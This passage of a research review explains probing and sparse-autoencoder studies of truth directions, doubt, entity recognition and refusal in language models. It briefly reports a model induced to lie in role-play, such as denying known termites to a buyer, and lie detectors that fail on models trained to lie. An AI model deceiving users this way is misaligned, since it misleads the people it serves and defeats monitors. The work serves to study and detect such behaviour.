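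$t_P$ carries the product of truth and polarity. Despite its name, it does not detect the word "not", because any fixed effect of that word is already in $\mu$. For statements about cities, the product indicates whether the city and the country belong together, which is the association that Marks and Tegmark had suspected. It is 1 for both "Toronto is in Canada" (true and affirmative) and "Toronto is not in Canada" (false and negated), and −1 for the two corresponding sentences about Chicago.

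The formula explains how a probe can be perfect on one kind of sentence and wrong on the other. A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements subtracts an average of $\mu - t_G - t_P$ from an average of $\mu + t_G + t_P$. Apart from a factor of two, this gives $w = t_G + t_P$. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are orthogonal, meaning at right angles, the score of a new statement is

$$w^\top(h - \mu) = \tau\left(\|t_G\|^2 + s\,\|t_P\|^2\right).$$

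For affirmative statements the two squared lengths add up. For negated statements one is subtracted from the other, so everything depends on which direction is longer:

| Lengths of $t_G$ and $t_P$ | Toronto is in Canada (true) | Chicago is in Canada (false) | Chicago is not in Canada (true) | Toronto is not in Canada (false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1 | 1.25 | −1.25 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
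| 1 and 0.5 | 1.25 | −1.25 | 0.75 | −0.75 |

With lengths of 0.5 and 1, the probe gets both negated sentences backwards. With equal lengths it can't distinguish them, and with lengths of 1 and 0.5 it gets all four sentences right. The affirmative scores in the top and bottom rows are identical, so tests on affirmative sentences can't distinguish these two cases. Negating half the training statements fixes the problem, because the $t_P$ terms in the formula then cancel in the averages and only $t_G$ remains.

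Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions by least squares from activations at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used statements on five topics and tested the directions on a sixth. On its own, $t_G$ classified both affirmative and negated statements well. $t_P$ also classified affirmative statements well, but its accuracy on negated ones was near zero, as expected from the formula. Adding statements with "and" or "or" did not reveal another direction of comparable importance. They found the same structure in Gemma-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and the base version of Llama-3-8B.

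Even after the team removed both directions from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, apparently using signals specific to that topic.

They also built a classifier, TTPD, that combines the score along $t_G$ with a direction for polarity itself. Its average accuracy compares with the two older methods as follows:

| Test | TTPD | Logistic regression | CCS |
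|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative and negated statements on a new topic | 94% | 94% | 82% |
| Statements with "and" or "or" | 75% | 70% | 70% |
| Lies and truthful replies in role-play | 95% | 79% | 73% |

In the role-play test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the statements itself. In one scenario it played an estate agent who badly needed to sell a house with hidden termites, and told the buyer it knew of no bugs. The test is small, with 49 clear lies and 55 clear truths, and one of the researchers sorted the replies by hand. Logistic regression, trained on the same affirmative and negated statements as TTPD, did just as well on new topics. TTPD, which models truth and polarity separately, did better only when the form of the text changed.

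### The general direction takes over in the middle layers

Layer 12 turns out to be a special place to look. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate logistic probe at every layer of four instruction-tuned models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. Their main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They also varied how much work it takes to verify a statement:

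| Task | What the model must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | Recall one fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| F1 | Recall a fact and apply "not" | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| F2 | Recall two facts joined by "and" | It is the case both that Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| F3 | Count over two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
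| F4 | Count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these five cities are in Germany. |
| F5 | Count twice over six cities | Exactly 2 of these six cities are in Germany and 1 in Greece. |
| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

(The examples for F2, F4 and F5 are shortened.) Each set had between 1,000 and 2,000 statements, half of them true. The false sums were off by at most 10, so a rough estimate would rarely show that they were wrong.

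From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on single affirmative facts separated new true and false statements of the same type almost perfectly. On negated facts, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Their success on affirmative facts therefore doesn't show that the model represents truth by layer 4. In the middle layers, probes trained on affirmative facts worked on negated facts too.

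To explain the change, Poulis and colleagues measured what share of the truth-related variation in the activations lay along each direction. At layer 7 the share was about 0.38 for $t_P$ and 0.1 for $t_G$. At layer 12 both shares were about 0.33, and by layer 16 the share for $t_G$ was larger and the share for $t_P$ was falling. In the worked example, variation along a direction grows with the square of its length, so the shares at layer 7 correspond to $t_P$ being about twice as long as $t_G$. This matches the top row of the table, where the probe reverses. The shares at layer 12 match the middle row.

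On this evidence, the two equally important directions at layer 12 are an intermediate stage, and a study of that layer alone would miss the change. The rotation that Marks and Tegmark saw in LLaMA-2-13B, from opposite to perpendicular to aligned, is consistent with this.

Poulis and colleagues describe the early probes as mainly capturing sentence polarity. Polarity alone can't produce this reversal, because every statement in the negated set has the same polarity, so a pure "not" detector would score 0.5 there. The early layers seem to encode that Paris is associated with France and not with Australia. The model combines this association with the "not" only later, which produces something that behaves like truth. The negation experiments in the previous section found a similar order, with the "not" merging first with nearby words and affecting the answer position later.

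### Counting and arithmetic

Probes worked almost perfectly from the early or middle layers for statements that a model can check by recalling one or two facts. For arithmetic and for counting over longer lists, a usable direction emerged only in much later layers. Results for the two-city counting task resembled those for the recall tasks, probably because a model can check both cities without counting. Performance dropped with three cities, and adding more made little further difference.

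Directions learned from easy tasks also failed to carry over to hard ones. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probe for single facts worked on negated and joined facts but did much worse on the longer counting tasks. A probe trained on two-city counting had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city counting, while one trained on five-city counting reached 0.82, so the activations did contain information about the correct count, but along a different direction. In arithmetic, a probe trained on single operations did well on other single operations but poorly on problems with two or three. A probe trained on two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on three.

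These figures have at least two possible explanations. The model may not have worked out the answer, leaving little for a probe to find, or it may have stored the answer in a form that a linear probe at the final token misses. Poulis and colleagues did not check how often the models themselves could answer the questions, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations. The harder statements were also longer, which may have made them harder to classify regardless of how much reasoning they required.

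The decline limits what can be concluded when a probe fails on a user's false claim. A low truth score on "Exactly two of these five cities are in Germany" might mean that the model considers the claim false, or that the probe is measuring an axis unrelated to that judgement.

### Asking the model to judge

In most of these studies, the model reads a statement without being given a task. Poulis and colleagues compared this with a prompt that put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For the recall tasks, the truth directions from these prompts were almost perpendicular to the ones from bare statements. Different wordings of the request produced similar directions, so the change depended little on the exact phrase. Probes trained on bare single facts or their negations performed sharply worse at some layers when the prompt asked for a judgement.

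Asking for a judgement also improved how well probes transferred between some tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on bare one-step sums had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on the three recall tasks, which rose to 1.0 when the prompts asked for a judgement. For two-step sums, transfer was weak without the request and reached an AUROC of 0.96 with it. In the Gemma models, the improvement was mainly in transfer from counting to recall. Probes trained on recall remained unreliable on the harder counting tasks, however the request was worded.

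Extra text in the prompt does not by itself explain these effects. A nonsense sentence ("Green table running bright") or an instruction to read the statement, each followed by "Answer:", changed the directions less and did not improve transfer. Asking about correctness without adding "Answer" produced nearly the same directions as a bare statement. The effects seem to require both a request for a judgement and a cue for the model to give one.

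A probe trained on explicit true-or-false questions could misread a model's activations when a false claim appears in ordinary conversation. For example, a user who requests a packing list for Chicago, Canada, isn't asking the model to judge whether the location is correct.

### Do more capable models have a more consistent truth direction?

Layer choice can't explain every failure. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes reversed in the last eight or so layers of LLaMA-30B, where the account from Llama-3.1 would predict success. Their setup also differed in using an older model, a nonlinear probe and measurements on the word before the full stop.

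Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the fault lay with the model being probed. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions, one topic at a time:

| Model | Topics on which probes transferred, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 |
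| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the type of probe made almost no difference, and simple linear probes did as well as a neural network. This supports the view that the consistency comes from the model. The team also tested probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. Their AUROCs on statements about animals were 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the probes weren't creating a truth direction by themselves.

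However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, a threshold that even a barely useful probe could pass. They also probed each model at only one layer. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues later found $t_G$ and $t_P$ about equally strong in the instruction-tuned version. Part of the pattern could therefore reflect how fully each model had separated truth from association by the chosen layer. Comparing the same eight models across all layers would show how much of the larger models' advantage remains.

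AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a related trend in lie detection. Across 31 open models, detectors, including activation probes, worked better on more capable models when a prompt induced the lying. AISI also found that the activation probes did much worse on models trained to lie.

Bao and colleagues also trained probes in Llama-3.1-8B on affirmative and negated statements about single facts, then tested them on statements joined by "and" or "or". The probes did better than chance on all six topics, and did notably better with "and" than with "or" on three of them. "Or" may have been harder because the model has to accept a sentence that contains a false part, such as "either Malacca is in Malaysia or it is in Vietnam".

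The probes also worked on questions and answers. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, putting wrongly answered examples in the prompt made almost no difference to the probes. Burns and colleagues had seen a similar result with CCS.

Llama-3.1-8B wrote 20 answers to each trivia question from TriviaQA, and 55.3% of all the answers were correct. A probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were correct. These figures imply that only about 20% of the rejected answers were correct, so a rejection was evidence that an answer was wrong. But the probe also accepted nearly two thirds of the wrong answers. The activations may have contained signs of these errors that the probe missed, or they may have contained none. The team did not test whether the model uses the truth direction when it produces an answer.

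### Polarity and the unsupervised method

The objection about negation applies to CCS too, since its loss can reward any property that differs between paired statements. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) tested CCS on 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. Instead of plain facts, each pair contained a harmful claim about a group of people and a safe one, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields". Some pairs differed only by a "not", and others expressed the opposite view in different words.

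CCS gives each statement a probability with "Yes" after it and another with "No". Call these $a^+$ and $a^-$ for the safe statement and $b^+$ and $b^-$ for the harmful one. The Contradiction Index,

$$CI = a^+ b^+ + a^- b^-,$$

is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. With $a^+ = 0.92$, $b^+ = 0.14$, $a^- = 0.08$ and $b^- = 0.86$, it is about 0.20. If the probe gives "Yes" 0.85 for one statement and 0.88 for the other, and "No" the remainder, the index rises to about 0.77. A companion measure, Polar Consistency, checks that agreeing with the safe statement goes with rejecting the harmful one:

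$$PC = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(a^+ - b^-)^2 + (a^- - b^+)^2\right]\cdot \mathrm{sign}(a^+ - b^+)\cdot \mathrm{sign}(b^- - a^-).$$

The measure is close to 0 for a consistent probe and negative when "Yes" and "No" lead to opposite preferences. A probe that assigns 0.5 to every input also gets 0, so readers need the Contradiction Index (0.5 in that case) and the accuracy to interpret the measure.

Sadiekh and colleagues tested whether the probes depended on the meaning of "not" by replacing it with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed Polar Consistency by 0.274 and the Contradiction Index by 0.322 on average. Switching between pairs made with "not" and the mixed set, which included reworded pairs, changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. The word "not" was about equally common in harmful and safe statements, so a probe could not have distinguished them by its presence alone.

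CCS also worked better in larger models. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, it separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of layers, compared with 1.6% of layers in smaller models. Instruction-tuned versions were more consistent than base versions. The larger models were all Llama-3 or Gemma, while most of the smaller ones had older designs, so size was not the only difference.

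These results show that CCS can pick up a signal that depends on how "not" changes a sentence. They are weaker evidence that models represent truth, because a model could separate the pairs by detecting that "not" makes an insult harmless, without using any facts about the people described.

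## Is doubt represented separately from error?

Truth directions sort statements into true and false. A model's doubt about its own answer is something else, because a model can be sure and wrong or unsure and right. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks which planet has the shortest day, and the right answer is Jupiter. The model's probabilities could follow any of four patterns:

| Case | Jupiter | Saturn | Mars | Venus | Entropy |
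|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.17 |
| Confident and wrong | 1% | 97% | 1% | 1% | 0.17 |
| Unsure and right | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1.33 |
| Unsure and wrong | 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 1.33 |

The last column shows that the entropy is the same whether the favourite is Jupiter or Saturn. But in practice, doubt and error tend to occur together. Patel and colleagues used entropy to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B's answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.805. A feature that is more active before wrong answers may therefore be responding only to doubt, not to error itself.

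### Sorting features by doubt and by error

To separate doubt from error, Patel and colleagues compared groups of questions that differed in only one respect. They ran Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 14,042 exam questions from MMLU, using half to find features and half to test them. They classed the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as unsure, leaving out the middle half so that the groups would be clearly different.

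The researchers recorded how active every SAE feature was at every layer, at the last token of each question. They compared unsure right answers with confident right answers to find features linked to doubt, and confident wrong answers with confident right answers to find features linked to error. A feature passed a comparison if it was more active in the unsure or wrong group, with p < 0.05 on a Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether one group's values tend to be higher than another's.

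| Type of feature | More active when unsure | More active when wrong | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Yes | No | 700 | 7,766 |
| Error | No | Yes | 255 | 3,778 |
| Mixed | Yes | Yes | 102 | 934 |

The original names for the uncertainty, error and mixed features are "pure uncertainty", "pure incorrectness" and "confounded". The uncertainty signal was by far the strongest. For some uncertainty features, the averages of the two groups were more than six standard deviations apart, while the gap was below 0.8 standard deviations for every error and mixed feature.

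The team then took up to five of the strongest features of each type per layer and switched them off one at a time. Switching off a single uncertainty feature lowered Llama's accuracy by as much as 10.2 percentage points and Gemma's by as much as 8.7. These largest drops came from features in late layers. For 63 of the 160 uncertainty features tested in Llama, switching off the feature lowered entropy without reducing accuracy.

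Patel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty features are essential to the model. But the feature whose removal does the most damage in Llama is at layer 31, at the end of the network, just before the activation is converted into scores for the letters A to D. A feature there may track entropy because it helps produce those scores. If so, removing it would spoil the answer even if it did not represent doubt more broadly.

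Switching off error features one at a time barely changed accuracy, with an average change of −0.03 percentage points in Llama and −0.01 across 195 features in Gemma. The features were also nearly useless for predicting whether Llama's answer would be right. However, switching them off individually could miss an effect that many of them have together.

Mixed features gave the most striking result. The team kept those that they could switch off individually without lowering accuracy and with a fall in entropy, then switched them all off together on the held-out questions:

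| Model | Features switched off | Accuracy | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 61.91% | 0.824 |
| | 55 mixed | 63.01% | 0.205 |
| | 55 random | 61.96% | 0.818 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 67.65% | 0.529 |
| | 39 mixed | 67.85% | 0.278 |
| | 39 random | 67.63% | 0.528 |

The small gain in accuracy depended on how the team selected the features. When the team chose Llama's mixed features only for lowering entropy, accuracy fell by 10.8 points. Mixed features therefore do not always harm the model's answers.

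The fall in entropy from 0.824 to 0.205 could also make mistakes harder to spot for anyone who relies on the model's confidence. An entropy of 0.824 corresponds to putting about 75% of the probability on one option and splitting the rest evenly, and 0.205 to about 96%. The intervention made Llama nearly certain of its answers, 37% of which were still wrong.

Three of the mixed features at layer 18 predicted whether Llama's answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.787. If Llama answered only the 53% of questions it was predicted most likely to get right, its accuracy would rise from 62% to 81%. When the researchers instead offered "I don't know" as a fifth option, Llama chose it for only 9% of questions, and accuracy on the rest was 64%. Llama's activations therefore contain information about likely errors that the model barely uses when it can decline. But the entropy of the output had a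 slightly higher AUROC, at 0.805, so the three features do not reveal errors that the answer probabilities miss. Their practical advantage is that they are available halfway through the computation.

### Do separate error features exist?

The classification depends heavily on where the line between confident and unsure falls. When Patel and colleagues divided the questions at the median instead of comparing only the top and bottom quarters, 90.2% of Llama's mixed features stayed mixed, but only 7.5% of its error features stayed error features. In Gemma, the figures were 63.1% and 16.4%. Most of the error features that changed class became mixed, meaning they were also more active when the model was unsure.

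Patel and colleagues argue that the stricter threshold isolates the cleanest error features, so the fact that these features have no effect is informative. But a feature counts as "pure error" when the doubt comparison is not statistically significant, which can happen because the comparison includes too few questions to detect a weak link. The team also didn't correct for testing thousands of features. At p < 0.05, about 25 of every 1,000 features with no real link to error would pass the error comparison by chance if the test was two-sided, or about 50 if it was one-sided.

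These results are stronger evidence for a signal specific to doubt than for one specific to error. Many features respond to uncertainty even when every answer in the comparison is right, but few clearly respond to error and not to doubt.

On multiple-choice questions, if a model is bad at choosing option A, a feature that fires when the right answer is labelled A will look like an error feature. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues checked for such effects in Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters (*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, 2026). They presented questions from eight datasets with three prompt templates and four answer orders, then scored each feature for how much it depended on the answer letter, template, answer order or topic.

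Classifiers using up to 1,000 SAE features at the last prompt token did predict errors. They separated wrong from right answers with an average AUROC of 0.715, and confident wrong answers from confident right ones with an average of 0.739. The second comparison is close to the one Patel and colleagues used to define error features, so the result suggests that many features together can carry information that individual error features lack. However, the classifiers included features that depended on format, so some of their success may come from how the questions were formatted.

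Nourbakhsh and colleagues started with 81,304 candidate features, of which 2,205 passed the format checks and other filters. They narrowed these to 55 for the interventions, in which they changed each feature's strength on the text of the question or the options. Over 41,280 interventions, 35 wrong answers became right and 36 right answers became wrong. The selected features corrected 0.189% of wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for random features, but neither would be of much use for repairing mistakes.

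*HalluSAE* (2026) reported more specific error features, including some that fire when a model substitutes a wrong number or swaps one name for another. Nourbakhsh and colleagues applied an adapted version of its selection method to their own models. The chosen features predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.775, but random sets of active features reached 0.761. Of the 711 features the method used, 679 failed the format check in every setting where it selected them. The adaptation covered different models and only two layers of each, so it does not directly refute the original examples.

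### Names that a model recognises

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, an earlier study of a narrower kind of doubt, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. To find SAE features for known names, they took the share of known names on which each feature fired and subtracted the share of unknown names on which it fired. They reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown names. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four categories, so that a feature that worked only for films would rank low.

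The best feature for unknown names in Gemma 2 2B fired on "Wilson Brown", a made-up player, and "Turquoise Submarine", an invented Beatles song. The corresponding feature for known names fired on "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine". Even the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-name feature.

Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the model. Adding the unknown-name direction made it decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could make it decline a question about a famous player. Adding the known-name direction led it to invent facts about Wilson Brown. In the attention heads that fetch facts about a name, the unknown-name direction reduced attention to the name and the known-name direction increased it. These results suggested that the model declines because it detects an unfamiliar name.

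The steering was very strong, however, with an added vector about twice as long as the activation itself. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested whether the features have the same effect at the strengths they reach on ordinary text. They first reproduced the original result on 400 new questions about unknown names. Gemma 2 2B declined to answer 33% of them without steering and 79% with strong steering. They then set the unknown-name feature to a value near the top of its normal range, at the name's last token only. This raised the share declined by just 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Pushing the feature beyond its normal range at the same token raised the share by 12 points.

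They also swapped feature values between matched questions. Let $c_0$ be a question about a known name and $c_1$ a similar question about an unknown one, with $Z_0$ and $Z_1$ as the feature's normal values on the two. $Y(c, z)$ records whether the model declines question $c$ when the feature has value $z$. The share of the natural difference that the feature can reproduce is

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[Y(c_0, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)\right]}.$$

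Over 148 pairs, the model declined 41 more questions about unknown names than about known ones. Copying the unknown-name feature's value into the questions about known names made the model decline about 5 more of them, or 0.12 of the difference. A second measure is how much of the difference disappears when the feature's value is copied from the questions about known names into those about unknown names.

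| What was swapped | Difference reproduced | Difference removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Difference-of-means direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Difference-of-means direction, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |

Neither of the two SAE features had an effect clearly different from zero. The difference-of-means directions between known and unknown names worked better. In Llama, adding the direction was almost enough to reproduce the behaviour, but removing it changed little, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma, removing the direction had more effect than adding it.

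A test with alternative names supports the same conclusion. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher when a question used an entity's common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when it used a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole activation from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the published known-name feature lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The activation clearly contains recognition of the name, and the feature tracks that recognition but accounts for little of its effect on accuracy.

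The pattern also appears in a much larger model. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, a 2026 workshop paper, Vicentino found a feature in Qwen3.6-27B that separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814. Steering it did not make the model better at declining the right questions. Switching off 200 features at once had a large effect compared with switching off random ones, but it made the answers worse. Wrong answers about known names rose from 62% to 77%, and correct ones fell from 8% to 0%. Since only 8% of answers were correct to begin with, the model seems to have known little about even the "known" names, so the experiment is weak evidence about models that know their subject well.

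### When a model answers by default

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default. The Gemma results are usually read as showing the opposite, that a model declines by default and answers only when it recognises the name. Kazei's test set has 784 questions in three groups: well-known facts, obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and facts from after the model's knowledge cutoff (the date at which its training data supposedly end).

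| Questions | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| After the cutoff | 95 | 147 | 246 |

Qwen got two thirds of the obscure questions wrong without declining any. For example, it confidently named the wrong actor when asked who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars. It declined only questions about events after its training cutoff, nearly all of which mention a year. Qwen therefore appears to decline when a question mentions a recent date, rather than whenever it can't answer correctly.

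Kazei searched a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 32,768 features for signs that Qwen was about to decline to answer or to answer wrongly. Feature 2191 fired every time Qwen was about to decline, but also before 49% of wrong answers. Its direction makes the word "As" more likely, which is how Qwen usually begins when it declines, as in "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Adding the direction on 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly made "As" or a similar opening the most likely next word in all 30.

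Yet only about a third of those replies declined to answer. In the rest, Qwen wrote something like "As of 2024" and then gave an answer. Making Qwen start with the same word, without changing its activations, led it to decline at the same rate. The feature therefore seems to control how the reply opens, and the opening sometimes leads to a refusal. When Kazei pushed the activations away from refusal, along a direction found with a probe, Qwen gave wrong answers to most of the questions it had declined. It still correctly answered most of the questions it had got right before, so the direction had little to do with whether the model knew the fact.

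The search found no comparable feature for confident wrong answers. The features most associated with those answers tracked topics and phrasing. This fits the idea that Qwen answers by default and has no special internal state for making something up. But the SAE captured only about half of the variation in the activations, so it could have missed such a signal.

Llama-3.2-3B behaves more like Gemma. It declined 475 of the 487 post-cutoff questions it failed to answer correctly. It also had a clearer internal signal of error. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, a probe beat the best classifier using only the question's text and metadata by 24.9 percentage points at predicting whether Llama's answers were right. Leaving out the questions that Llama declined reduced this margin only to 20.8 points, so in this model the signal for an upcoming error is mostly separate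 from the signal for an upcoming refusal. The margin for Qwen3-1.7B was 4.4 points. Kazei suggests that the contrast comes from a stage of Llama 3's training that taught it to decline questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, but no experiment has isolated that stage.

The Qwen results also show why the probability of the words in a reply is a poor measure of doubt. Qwen's most confident wrong answers averaged about 95% probability per token, and its refusals scored just as high, since a model can be almost certain which words it will use to express ignorance.

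### Hesitation in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long workings before they answer, and these are full of apparent doubt: "wait", "perhaps", "let me check". Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, looked for the features behind such passages in a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten words that signal hesitation, reflection or a change of approach, and gave each SAE feature a score:

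$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu(i, D_R)}{\sum_j \mu(j, D_R)}\, H_i^{0.7} - \frac{\mu(i, D_{\neg R})}{\sum_j \mu(j, D_{\neg R})}.$$

Here $\mu(i, D_R)$ is the average strength of feature $i$ near the ten words, and $\mu(i, D_{\neg R})$ is its average strength everywhere else. $H_i$ is close to 1 if the feature responds equally to all ten words and close to 0 if it responds to only one. A high score means that the feature is much stronger near these words than elsewhere and responds to many of them.

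The researchers read examples for the 200 highest-scoring features and judged that 46 represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection. Amplifying some of these improved results on difficult benchmarks. Amplifying one uncertainty feature, number 61104, raised the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more problems out of 30. The gains on two larger benchmarks were 1.8 and 3 percentage points. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the feature was one of ten that the researchers chose for further testing, and they chose nine of the ten for having done best on one of the same benchmarks.

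None of the 46 features appeared in an SAE trained on the original Llama model and ordinary text. Between 51% and 60% appeared when the SAE was trained on both the reasoning model and reasoning text. Galichin and colleagues take this as evidence that the features are part of the model's reasoning. But training on DeepSeek-R1's output also teaches a model new verbal habits, and features for those habits would appear under the same conditions. This explanation is hard to rule out because the method selects features that are active near hesitant words.

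Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, explain why an SAE might favour words associated with reasoning over the reasoning itself. Its training penalises feature strength, which makes it drop small components. Imagine an activation in which the word "wait" contributes 3 along a single direction, while the reasoning contributes a vector of the same overall magnitude spread over 100 directions, about 0.3 along each. If the penalty removes up to 0.5 from every component, the signal for "wait" is reduced to 2.5 and the signal for reasoning disappears. Real SAEs are more complicated, but the example shows how an SAE can capture a simple cue and miss something more varied that occurs alongside it.

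They tested this on six models, using the 100 features in each setting that best separated reasoning text from ordinary web text. They first inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated a feature into ordinary text. This noticeably activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the setting. For 248 of the features that had not responded, they used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to guess what each one detected and then try to disprove the guess. It did this by writing text without reasoning that activated the feature and by rewording reasoning passages so that they no longer activated it. None of the 248 met the standard for a genuine reasoning feature.

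The tests included the SAE that Galichin and colleagues trained. Inserted words activated 77 of its top 100 features on one reasoning dataset and 59 on the other. However, Ma and colleagues selected features by a different method, so the results don't show how many of the original 46 would fail. The standard is also strict, since it would reject a feature that responds to both hesitant wording and actual reconsideration. The main experiments also don't include a feature already known to track meaning, which would have shown whether any feature could pass ten rounds of attempts to make it respond incorrectly.

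The improved benchmark scores don't answer the question either. Ma and colleagues point out that earlier work had improved results on such benchmarks with simple changes of wording. A feature that only makes the model write "wait" more often could raise scores, because the model then has to continue from "wait" and may check its work. Similarly, the opening word "As" changed the rest of some of Qwen's replies.

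### What a "doubt feature" may be tracking

A feature that someone has labelled "doubt" could be responding to low confidence in an answer, to an unrecognised name or to hedging words. These often occur together, but simple examples can separate them. The entries below are what one would expect of a typical model, not measurements:

| Text | Low confidence | Unrecognised name | Hedging words |
|---|---|---|---|
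| When was the player Wilson Brown born? | Yes | Yes | No |
| How many free throws did Michael Jordan miss in 1991? | Yes | No | No |
| Perhaps Paris is the capital of France. | No | No | Yes |
| Chicago is in Canada. | No | No | No |

Some known features probably combine several of these. Ferrando and colleagues found one in an older Gemma model that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones (AUROC 0.732). In ordinary text, it fires on sentences about things that nobody has disclosed or established, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. It may represent missing information in general, whether only the model lacks it or everyone does. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, features for hedging language and abstract concepts are among those most associated with wrong answers, while features for names, numbers and specific facts are associated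 with right ones. No single feature explained even 6% of the variation in correctness, while a linear probe explained more than 35%.

The last example in the table matters most for false claims. A model should reject "Chicago is in Canada", but all three kinds of doubt feature could stay inactive because both names are familiar, the wording is firm and the model has high confidence about where Chicago is. That confidence is the model's basis for rejecting the claim.

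## When does a truth signal count as a belief?

A person who believes that Chicago is in the United States will say so when asked, and will object to a travel plan that includes Canadian customs. A probe that separates true from false statements about cities shows much less than this. Some researchers, including Murray Shanahan, object to saying that a bare language model knows or believes anything, because it only predicts how a text continues.

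In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein reply that this objection confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Evolution favoured humans who left descendants, yet humans came to track the truth about some things. A model trained to predict text might likewise represent what is true because that improves its predictions. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as an open empirical question and propose four standards for answering it.

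### Four standards

| Standard | What it requires | A case that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The signal is mostly right about plain facts that the model should know | The signal marks half of all simple statements about cities wrongly |
| Coherence | The signal respects logic and doesn't depend on wording | "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both score as true |
| Uniformity | One way of reading the signal works for every topic | A high score means "true" for cities and "false" for numbers |
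| Use | The model relies on the signal as it would on a belief | Reversing the signal for "umbrellas keep people dry" never changes the model's advice for rainy days |

Each standard is a matter of degree, and none is enough by itself. Accuracy can only be tested on settled facts, not on open questions such as whether free will exists. But settled facts tend to be widely accepted and easy to verify online, so a probe could score well by detecting either of those properties instead of truth. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, because a model trained on misleading text could reasonably hold false beliefs. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains why a model performs well.

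Coherence can be tested without an answer key. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent signal should give "even" and "odd" probabilities that add up to 1. However, a signal can be coherent without representing truth, a weakness that CCS shares. Sentences that are true in a novel obey the same logic as sentences that are true in the world, so a signal for "true in this story" would also pass the test.

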